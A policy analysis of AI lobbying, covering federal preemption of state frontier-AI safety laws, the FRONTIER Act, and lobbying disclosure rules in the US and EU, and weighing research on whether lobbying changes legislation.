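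The Utah case matters most for frontier AI safety because it concerned the same kind of law as SB 53. The administration needed little legal power there, since a letter to state legislators doesn't have to hold up in court. Governors in other states signed AI laws despite the pressure. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although CCIA had asked for a veto.

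### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the framework would have stopped states from regulating AI development at all. CCIA welcomed it the same day, while EPIC called it "light on protection". Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reports that lobbyists who had spent a year focused on the White House turned back to Congress, since only Congress could enact the framework.

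Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used or deployed AI.

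According to a document from Trahan's office, the laws the bill would preempt included California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. The bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, but it allowed state attorneys general to enforce the federal duties.

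Those duties looked a lot like California's. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, incidents and the internal use of models. The maximum penalty was $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 sets it at $1 million per violation. For frontier models, the main loss to states would have been the freedom to pass stricter laws, more than the protections they already had.

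Safety groups objected mainly to states losing that freedom. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

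The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Separate clauses preserve general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors and state purchasing rules.

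Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The narrowing therefore removed many of child-safety and consumer groups' reasons to object, while still limiting the laws that safety groups cared about most. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, including one with transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties for advanced AI developers, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

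### The arguments for and against one national rule

Supporters say that separate state laws are costly to follow and may conflict. In the committee's release, the American Innovators Network said the patchwork had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups". The Consumer Technology Association (2025) argued that a moratorium would keep markets open, protect American leadership in AI and give Congress time to write a national framework. Supporters on the list also warned repeatedly about losing to China.

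Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output.

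Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, which is a lot for a national company to follow. But the startup argument is weak for frontier AI safety, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on large developers. Those developers face some differences between the two laws, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but a company that meets that deadline will normally meet California's too.

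Opponents reply that Congress has no comparable law to replace the state ones. Carson described state legislators as a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress stalled on technology rules. A moratorium without a federal standard would have put nothing in place of the state laws. Conservative opponents also argue that states should decide for themselves, however good the federal law is.

The argument about a missing federal law is weaker if the federal bill is strong. That leaves the question of who can correct the law if it proves too weak. Under the June draft, states would have had to wait three years or persuade Congress to act. That might matter a good deal for models that change every few months, but supporters can answer that a national market shouldn't have to follow whichever state moves first.

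### Where the developers disagreed

In June 2025, Google and Meta specifically supported the Senate text, while Anthropic's chief executive opposed a moratorium. A year later, the companies disagreed more about the terms of preemption. Anthropic wanted a rigorous federal law before any preemption, and later circulated its own preemption bill. OpenAI suggested modelling the federal standard on existing state laws.

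Both positions allow preemption in return for federal duties, an exchange that Cruz's text had not offered. The associations also disagree. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, although the bill would have given it part of the national standard it wanted. CCIA may have considered the duties too strict or the preemption too narrow.

### After the midterms

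Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Rijo concluded that this closed the Republican route to preemption for at least two years.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's central bargain. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. States could keep adding duties, so the industry would lose most of what it wanted from a single standard. It could also be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective, for example if it has a shorter reporting deadline but lower fines than the federal one.

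Democrats can't pass such a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 needed for most bills in the Senate. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could also veto a bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

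Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a chance for light federal rules. He writes for Cato, which was on the June 2025 list. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but doesn't expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in the same election, so the number of state AI laws may well grow while Congress negotiates.

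If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan had not released the full text of her revised version by the end of November.

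## What other disclosure rules would have shown

Federal lobbying filings leave out the filer's position, its spending on each subject, most donors and the cost of advertising. California, New York and the European Union collect some of this information. The table compares their rules with the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA).

| | LDA | California | New York | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
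| Bills | Named, often with vague notes | Named or described | Named by number | Hard to trace |
| Position on each bill | No | No | No | No |
| Money per issue | No | No | No | No |
| Funders of lobbying groups | Those that give over $5,000 a quarter and help direct the lobbying | Members' payments to lobbying coalitions | Sources of over $2,500, with wide exemptions | Major funders of non-commercial groups |
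| Meetings | Chamber or agency only | No | Person or body lobbied | Some officials and members of parliament publish theirs |
| Grassroots lobbying | No | Yes, with the larger payees | Yes, above $5,000 | Part of the total budget |

### California

Organisations that lobby California's government file a report by the end of the month after each quarter. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) tells them to leave out bills that they only monitored and bills that died before the quarter began. TechEquity Collaborative therefore shouldn't have listed SB 1047 in its report for early 2025. A similar federal rule would have removed most of the American Security Fund's list of about 25 measures.

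Filers don't divide their spending by bill. In one of the manual's examples, a lobbying firm reports $9,000 from one client for three bills and $10,000 from another for two. One bill is on both lists, and a reader can't tell how much of the $19,000 was for work on that bill.

California's main advantage over the federal system is that its disclosure rules cover grassroots lobbying. Even an organisation with no lobbyists must report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions, including the cost of urging other people to contact officials. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet* (2016) explains that filers must name anyone they paid $2,500 or more and add a code for the main purpose, such as advertising, research or coalition building. Journalists presumably used reports like these to learn in 2024 that two groups funded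 by Google had spent nearly all their money on advertising firms.

In 2022, Governor Newsom signed SB 459, which will require disclosure of the positions some advertisements take on bills (California Common Cause, *Newsom Signs Bill Shining Light on Statewide Lobbying Activity*, 2022). The version described in the California Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis* requires anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on ads about a specific bill to report the cost, the bill and the ad's position within 72 hours. It also requires the ad to show the payer's legal name.

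These rules will take effect one year after the state certifies a new online filing system. *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* (Lathan, 2026) reports that California has spent ten years and $92 million on that system. The California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System Project CARS Updates* gives a launch date of 16 February 2027. If the state certifies the system that day, the rules will take effect in February 2028.

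### New York

New York does more than the others to identify who pays for lobbying. Under the state law published in the New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* (2022), an organisation that lobbies on its own behalf must name every source that gave more than $2,500 towards that lobbying and state the amount. The rule applies if the organisation spent over $15,000 on lobbying in a year and the lobbying made up at least 3 percent of its total spending. Bills and lobbying costs appear in reports every two months, but funders are named in half-yearly reports, according to the New York Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government's *Contribution Reporting Requirements*.

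The law has several exemptions:

- Membership dues don't count as contributions.
- Charities don't have to name their funders.
- Social welfare groups are exempt if they work in a field, such as civil rights, where naming donors is likely to lead to harassment.
- Any other group can ask the state's lobbying commission to keep a donor's name private because of a risk of harm or reprisals.

The exemption for dues matters most for AI lobbying. A trade association funded by dues, as TechNet probably is, may not have to name any of its members. The same exemption might cover the payments that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator made to the American Innovators Network.

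Since January 2025, a "structured coalition" has had to name in its funding reports any members that meet the other thresholds, according to the National Law Review. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations require lobbying reports to name both the client that signs the contract and the "beneficial" client for whom the work is done.

### The European register

The European Union's register is voluntary, but organisations generally must join it before meeting members of the European Parliament. Companies and trade associations declare a yearly lobbying budget. Organisations that call themselves non-commercial declare their whole budget and their major funders.

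The latest analysis is LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), produced with Corporate Europe Observatory. Both groups campaign for stricter lobbying rules. They found 23 technology companies and associations with declared budgets of at least €1 million each, and €73 million in total. That was more than any other sector and 58 percent more than in 2020. These were among the largest:

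| Company | Declared yearly budget | Increase since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | €5.75 million |
| Amazon | €9 million | €7.25 million |
| Apple | €8 million | €6 million |
| Microsoft | €7 million | €2 million |
| Qualcomm | €4.5 million | €3.25 million |

Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that an earlier study by the same two groups put the whole digital industry's spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that the ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million of that. The €151 million total is higher than the €73 million figure because it also covers organisations with smaller budgets, so the two figures don't show a fall in spending.

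AI was the most lobbied subject in the EU in the first half of 2025, and large technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Amazon met European Commission officials most often, while Meta had the most meetings with members of parliament. These figures don't show how many meetings were about the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, or the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. The nearest figure is LobbyControl's count of 114 companies and 9 civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five Commission workshops that fed into the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to loosen the AI Act and data protection rules.

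The budgets are rough because companies choose a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999, and the analysis uses the bottom of each one. Some entries are inconsistent. The European Biogas Association declared a lobbying budget of less than €100,000 but also said it had paid €156,000 to outside consultants. Organisations must update their entries every year, but there is no common deadline, so a comparison can mix figures from different years.

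LobbyControl's 2025 complaint to the register's staff led to €47.7 million in changes, about 95 percent of that amount from entries that were reduced or removed. At least among the entries it challenged, overstatement was the larger problem in money terms, though LobbyControl is most concerned about under-reporting.

The register discloses less than American filings about the subjects of lobbying. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, found it difficult to learn which laws a group had targeted or what it wanted. They tried to infer this by comparing lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and amendments. When they tested the method against known connections such as retweets, it ranked a connected pair above an unconnected one about 77 percent of the time. A match shows similar views, which may not result from lobbying.

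### The children's safety coalition under each set of rules

OpenAI's funding of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition became widely known on 1 April 2026, two weeks after the coalition's launch. None of the four systems would have required a lobbying report about the March campaign before then.

California's lobbying reports for January to March were due on 30 April. If the campaign counted as an attempt to influence a bill, those reports would have named the public affairs firms it paid. A "lobbying coalition" must also disclose payments from its members, which could have revealed OpenAI's share. But the March emails only asked groups to endorse general principles, so OpenAI could have argued that the work wasn't lobbying at all. (Its $10 million for the ballot measure was already public under California's campaign finance rules.)

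If a similar campaign had run in New York, the half-yearly report would have come out around mid-July. A group set up to influence legislation would easily pass the 3 percent test, so it would have had to name OpenAI unless the money counted as dues or the commission granted an exemption.

Under federal rules, the coalition would have had to report only if it had hired lobbyists. If it had, and OpenAI had both paid for the lobbying and helped direct it, OpenAI's name should have appeared in a filing by 20 April.

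In Brussels, a non-commercial group would have listed OpenAI as a major funder when it registered or at its next yearly update. But a group that only collected endorsements and never sought a meeting would have had little reason to register. In a similar European case in 2024, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" that claimed to represent European businesses. LobbyControl says at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. A reader could not have learned who organised the letter from the total budget in Meta's register entry.

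The groups that received the March emails needed to know about OpenAI before they signed, so a disclosure in the emails would have helped them more than any later report. SB 459 would not have required that disclosure, because it covers only ads about an identified bill or other official decision. Even where the law applies, a "paid for by" line naming the coalition wouldn't reveal its funder. Some jurisdictions require ads to list a group's top donors, according to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

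### An advertising campaign by a social welfare group

A social welfare group like Build American AI might spend $10 million a year, including $200,000 in May 2026 on ads urging people to oppose an AI bill.

| Rules | What the public would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | Nothing about the ads; the group's tax return might name a large contractor | As late as November 2027 |
| California | The bill, the cost and the larger vendors | 31 July 2026 |
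| California with SB 459 in force | Also the group's position | Within 72 hours |
| New York | The bill and the cost | 15 July 2026 |
| European Union | The group's major funders and whole budget, if it registered | At the next yearly update |

None of the American rules would identify the donors. New York's comes closest, but $200,000 is 2 percent of the group's spending, and the duty to name donors starts at 3 percent. The percentage test favours large national groups. One that spends $50 million a year could put almost $1.5 million into lobbying New York without naming any donors, while a local group with a budget of $100,000 would reach both thresholds at just over $15,000.

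If the ads warned about China and mentioned no bill, as Build American AI's influencer campaign reportedly did, the state rules probably wouldn't apply. The European register defines lobbying broadly enough to include indirect work like this, but the work would appear only as part of a yearly total.

### Proposals to change the federal law

Congress is considering several changes to the LDA that address different gaps. The *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*, introduced in the House in January 2026, would cover more people. According to Congress.wiki, it would lower the 20 percent time threshold to 10 percent and treat paid advisers who direct or substantially influence a lobbying contact as if they had made it themselves. That could bring in former officials who advise AI companies on strategy but leave the meetings to others. An employee could reach the new threshold with about six and a half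 days of lobbying work in a quarter, instead of thirteen.

The Senate passed the *Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in December 2025. *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (Inside Political Law, 2025) groups it with other bills on foreign influence. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2026) describes a bill aimed at secret donors to election campaigns, so the bill probably wouldn't cover ads that mention no candidate.

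None of these bills appears to require disclosure of positions, spending by issue or grassroots costs. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reported in April that Congress had shown little interest in revising the law, although influencers, polling and paid grassroots work were a growing part of major campaigns.

Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin already require lobbyists to report their positions on bills, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). Filings on Colorado's AI Act should therefore show which side each lobbyist was on. A New York bill, S9557, would add four options for reporting a position: support, support with proposed amendments, opposition, and opposition absent proposed amendments. It passed only the Senate in 2026. A Maryland bill, described in the Maryland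 General Assembly's *Maryland Public Ethics Law* (2026), would also require lobbyists to report their positions.

A position field would be easy to add, and it would separate allies from opponents in most of the federal filings on AI. Google's stance on SB 1047, "oppose unless amended", is nearly the same as one of New York's four options, so the field would have described it accurately. Meta's "concerns" fit none of the four, though SB 459's list for advertisements includes "neutral expressing concerns". A position is also hard to interpret without the requested amendments. Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature changed it, which would have looked mild on a form, but the changes it wanted included removing a planned state regulator.

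Spending by issue is harder to report, because a lobbyist may discuss five bills in one meeting. But California makes firms separate state lobbying from federal lobbying and legal work when one payment covers all three. A company could similarly estimate the share of its lobbying spending that concerned AI, though an estimate for each bill would be less reliable.

### The case against more disclosure

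Donor disclosure raises the most serious constitutional objection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because its members had faced threats and lost jobs. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

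Courts have been more willing to uphold lobbying disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying law, but only after reading it to cover only direct communication with Congress. In 2009, a federal appeals court upheld the LDA's rule on naming organisations that pay for and help direct a coalition's lobbying. A requirement to report positions would therefore probably survive a challenge, since it wouldn't reveal donors. A federal rule on grassroots spending would be easier to challenge, and a rule that exposed all of a group's donors would be easier still.

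Harassment is a concern in AI policy too. An employee of an AI developer who gives money to one of its critics may fear losing their job. OpenAI has subpoenaed some of its critics for information about their funders. New York's exemption could protect such donors, but a small group would first have to persuade the commission that the danger was real.

More disclosure rules would also burden a small group like Encode far more than Meta. Congress.wiki warns that wider registration could discourage lawful advocacy and take staff time away from other work. California's lobbyists' association argued in IGA's *Opposition to SB 459* (2021) that the existing reports already gave the public enough financial detail. That is hard to accept for AI bills, because those reports show so little about spending on SB 1047.

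States also need staff to check what filers report. The California Franchise Tax Board, which audits lobbyists, said it lacked the resources for its existing workload and would need two more people to cover SB 459.

A higher threshold would answer many of the objections to naming donors. A rule that required groups to name only those who gave $100,000 or more for lobbying or issue advertising would still have covered OpenAI's $10 million in California, but not an employee who gave $3,000 to a safety group. The law would also have to require groups to trace money through intermediaries, since a large donor could otherwise avoid being named by giving to one non-profit and having it pass the money to another.

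## What is known about the effect of lobbying on legislation

Even complete disclosure would show only who asked lawmakers for what and how much they spent on lobbying, not whether the requests changed any law. Researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly outside AI, and their estimates still range from almost no effect to a large one.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing bills that attracted lobbying with bills that did not is a poor test of lobbying's effect, because lobbyists choose which bills to work on. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. None of the 78 policies that the main energy lobbies ignored became law, compared with 8.4 percent of those on which only supporters lobbied and 13.8 percent of those on which both sides lobbied.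 The rate was probably highest where both sides lobbied because opponents save their money for bills that have a real chance of passing. Conway and colleagues found that companies also tend to lobby more when policymaking is most active.

Steady spending also makes the effect of lobbying hard to measure. A firm that lobbies one year has a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, according to research reviewed in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013). If a company spends about the same every year and gets about the same treatment, researchers can't use changes over time to estimate what its lobbying achieves. Only about 10 percent of publicly traded firms lobby on their own behalf, and those are presumably the ones that expect to gain from it. A return calculated from them would be too high for companies in general.

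Lobbyists also spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. De Figueiredo and Richter found a growing consensus that they approach allies and undecided members but not staunch opponents. An ally would often have voted the same way without the meeting, so the lobbyist may mainly be adding practical help. In an interview for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), one lobbyist described sorting the House into 223 members against a policy, 131 for it and 81 mixed, then giving the counts to party whips. Such help could get a bill passed without the lobbyist directly persuading anyone.

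Lobbying's effect is hardest to detect when it stops a proposal from being introduced. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, point out that a company lobbying to keep existing law often gets a result that nobody can see. If a state senator drops the idea of an AI testing bill after talking with a lobbyist, researchers have no bill number, committee analysis or vote to find.

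A bill's failure can be misleading because its provisions may still pass in another bill. Kang cites a solar tax credit that failed with one energy bill and became law in the 2008 bank bailout. Supporters of AI preemption tried something similar by moving their proposal from the budget bill to the defense bill, but they did not succeed.

### What the general studies found

To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner and colleagues picked organisations at random from lobbying filings, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which issue they had most recently worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

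Money predicted the results poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of the 64 issues where a comparison was possible. The side with more campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time, and the side with more former officials as lobbyists won 55 percent. None of these figures differs significantly from 50 percent. But with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the bigger spender's true success rate could still be 60 percent, though not 80 percent.

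One explanation is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so they win or lose together, and that a strong push by one side tends to bring out the other. The fight over the AI moratorium fits this explanation. Google and Meta were on the same list of supporters as think tanks and local chambers of commerce, and the proposal was so broad that it brought out opponents who rarely work together.

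The existing law was a much better predictor of which side would win. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues, although when it did change, the change was usually large. On frontier AI, the status quo favoured companies that wanted no federal safety law, because none existed, and opponents of preemption, because states were free to pass their own laws. Congress's failure to pass either a safety bill or a preemption bill is therefore roughly what one would expect even if lobbying had no effect. The advantage of the status quo is also a reason to discount TechNet's 87 percent success rate.

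Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is unimportant, because the status quo may itself reflect earlier lobbying and a group needs staff and contacts to take part at all. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that the positions of a few entrenched groups do influence policy, even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. If that is right, the US Chamber of Commerce's position matters more than total spending.

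Kang's estimates for energy policy are smaller still. Kang sorted the main companies and associations into coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable coalitions, and built a model in which each one decides how much to spend on each policy. On average, all their lobbying together changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.054 percentage points. Even $3 million from a single opponent with no rivals would have lowered a policy's chance by at most about 1.2 points, and the same sum in support would have raised it by about 0.05. (That gap disappears under a different version of the model, so it is less secure than the small average effect.)

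emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Ashwin Rode of the University of Chicago estimated that lobbying cut the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. That reduction is more than 30 times the largest effect Kang found for any policy.

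The studies differ in both method and subject. Over 70 percent of the policies Kang studied never reached the House or Senate floor, while Waxman–Markey was a major bill that would have cost some companies a great deal. SB 1047 and the moratorium look more like Waxman–Markey, so the very small average effect Kang found may be a poor guide to the effect of lobbying on them.

Some of the best-designed studies suggest that whether lobbying works depends on connections. De Figueiredo and Richter describe one on universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are grants that Congress directs to a named recipient. Lobbying clearly increased a university's earmarks if its legislator sat on an appropriations committee, but had no detectable effect otherwise. In another, lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 23 percent of their revenue when that senator left office.

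Six years after that review, Bombardini and Trebbi still listed the central problem of determining what the law would have been without the lobbying as unresolved. They warned readers not to expect their article to settle whether lobbying is good or bad.

### How a tiny effect can pay for itself

Companies might seem foolish to spend millions on something that hardly changes a bill's chances. But lobbying pays whenever

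*change in the bill's chance of passing* × *value of the outcome to the company* > *cost of the lobbying*.

In Kang's data, the coal coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. At those averages, the lobbying would break even if it changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.036 percentage points, or about one in 2,750. Kang estimates an average effect of 0.054 points, which would make the expected gain about $433,000, roughly $140,000 more than the coalition spent.

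That is a return of 49 percent. Kang's own estimate for coal is 146 percent, presumably higher because the model calculates the return for each policy separately and allows for how rivals would have reacted. The model also assumes that groups choose their spending to maximise their expected gain, which almost guarantees a positive return, and the data determine its size.

The same arithmetic works for AI, though nobody has published the figures it requires. Suppose a federal safety law would cost OpenAI $200 million. The $1.2 million the company spent on all its federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 would pay for itself if it lowered the law's chance of passing by 0.6 percentage points. A safety group can't recover its costs this way, because the benefits of preventing a disaster go to the public.

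Lobbying can raise a policy's chance of passing by enough to be profitable but too little for researchers to detect. When about 8 percent of policies pass, a simple comparison would need roughly four million lobbied policies and four million unlobbied ones to detect a difference of 0.054 percentage points. Slobozhan and colleagues had about 103,000 bills in total. High returns are therefore weak evidence that lobbyists control what becomes law. If a study finds no effect, that is also only weak evidence that companies waste their money on lobbying.

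### Studies of AI policy

Research on AI lobbying mostly concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 about the methods AI companies were using to influence American policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than the strict licensing that critics often accuse large companies of wanting.

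Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to say when a law has gone against the public interest. The study is useful evidence of what informed people see companies doing, but it can't show that any of it worked. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the study took place months before the decisive votes on SB 1047.

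*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is a larger catalogue published in June 2026. It defines 27 mechanisms of capture and lists 249 instances found in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. The counts reflect what journalists report, and they include arguments and alleged breaches of copyright law as well as lobbying. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, though they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

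Neither study compares companies' requests with the wording of laws, but researchers could adapt a method that Suresh and colleagues developed. For each of nearly 89,000 amendments in the European Parliament, they had a language model write a sentence that a lobby group might have used in a position paper to ask for the change. They then looked for real position papers that resembled that sentence. A version for AI bills could use letters to committees, and could include dates so that it counts only requests made before the change.

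Differences in text between lobbied and unlobbied bills may also reflect the bills' subjects rather than lobbyists' influence. Slobozhan and colleagues assumed that lobbying changes a bill's text, and their classifier was most accurate, at 88 percent, on the most heavily lobbied bills. But their data included 6,943 lobbied health bills and 3,364 unlobbied ones, compared with only 414 lobbied commemorations and 3,934 unlobbied ones, so software that only recognised these subjects would do better than chance.

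### Grading the evidence in the AI cases

The records of the California, New York and federal bills allow a rougher comparison. In the table, "request and match" means someone asked for a change, in public or in a document, and lawmakers then made it. "Timing only" means the change followed pressure, but no specific request is known. "Assertion only" means someone says lobbying or money caused the result. "Refused" means lawmakers rejected the request.

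| Bill | What someone wanted | Who wanted it | Evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Remove the planned state regulator | Anthropic | Request and match | Budget deficit |
| SB 1047 | Limit the shutdown duty to models a developer controls | CalChamber | Request and match | The duty was unworkable for open models |
| SB 1047 | A veto | US Chamber of Commerce | Request and match | Newsom's own views |
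| SB 1047 | Regulate uses instead of models | Business Software Alliance, CalChamber | Refused | – |
| SB 53 | Drop outside audits | Industry critics | Timing only | Fear of another veto |
| SB 53 | Stop the bill | CalChamber, TechNet | Refused | – |
| RAISE Act | Use California's text | Tech:NYC, AI companies | Request and match | Consistency between states |
| RAISE Act | Weaken the bill by threatening its supporters | Leading the Future | Assertion only | Consistency between states |
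| RAISE Act | A veto | Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice and others | Refused | – |
| Budget bill | A moratorium on state AI laws | Google, Meta and others | Refused by the Senate | – |
| Budget bill | Remove the moratorium | Demand Progress and others | Request and match | Republican senators' own objections |
| 2025 executive order | Action against state AI laws | Technology donors, according to Public Citizen | Assertion only | Trump's own support for preemption |
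| FRONTIER Act | Let stricter state laws stand | Safety groups | Request and match, in an outline only | Democrats' election victory |

Anthropic's request is the best evidence of influence in the table, because the company made it in a dated letter less than four weeks before lawmakers removed the regulator from the bill.

The RAISE Act gets the same grade on weaker grounds, because Tech:NYC made its public request so soon before Governor Hochul's proposal that the group may already have known what she was planning. If so, the request would look influential even though the proposal was coming anyway.

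In these cases, the industry was more successful at weakening bills than at stopping them. The exception is SB 1047, which was vetoed after the legislature had already accepted several of its opponents' requests. These cases are too few and too well known to give a success rate, and the scale is biased towards groups that put their requests in writing. A private threat to fund a legislator's opponent could have more effect than any letter and still rank as assertion only.

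### What else could explain the outcomes

Lawmakers' own views are the strongest alternative to lobbying as an explanation for legislative outcomes. About 40 percent of the advocates whom Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials themselves. When they compared whole sides of an issue, the only resource associated with success was support from government officials, especially committee leaders and senior department officials. Scott Wiener and Ted Cruz fit this pattern, since each was pushing his own policy and looking for outside help. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had reasons to oppose the moratorium that did not depend on safety groups.

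Party control explains some of the federal outcomes, especially the change to the FRONTIER Act after the midterms. It can't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, because Democrats controlled California's government throughout. It also doesn't explain why the Senate voted against the moratorium, which Republicans had written.

Public opinion probably has more effect on whether a legislature acts than on the details of the law. Voters may want AI companies to face some rules, but few are likely to have had a view on whether a developer should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days. Lobbyists do have views on such details, and they have less competition in influencing them.

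The effect of competition between states is harder to separate from the effect of lobbying. Meta warned Wiener that SB 1047 would make California unfavourable for AI development, and Newsom was also worried about innovation. If he would have had that worry without hearing it from companies, the warning made no difference. But companies know more than a governor about where they might invest, so such warnings may have been how lobbying influenced him.

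The most favourable view of lobbying is that it gives lawmakers expertise they lack. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable for this reason, particularly in AI. For example, CalChamber complained that an exemption in SB 1047 was unworkable. The information was accurate and the committee acted on it, though by making the bill stricter.

Lobbyists' requests often reflect both expertise and self-interest. For example, CalChamber's objection to the shutdown duty was accurate, and it also suited developers. Legislators can check such claims more easily if they have technical advisers who don't work for the industry, which is one of the changes Wei and colleagues recommend.
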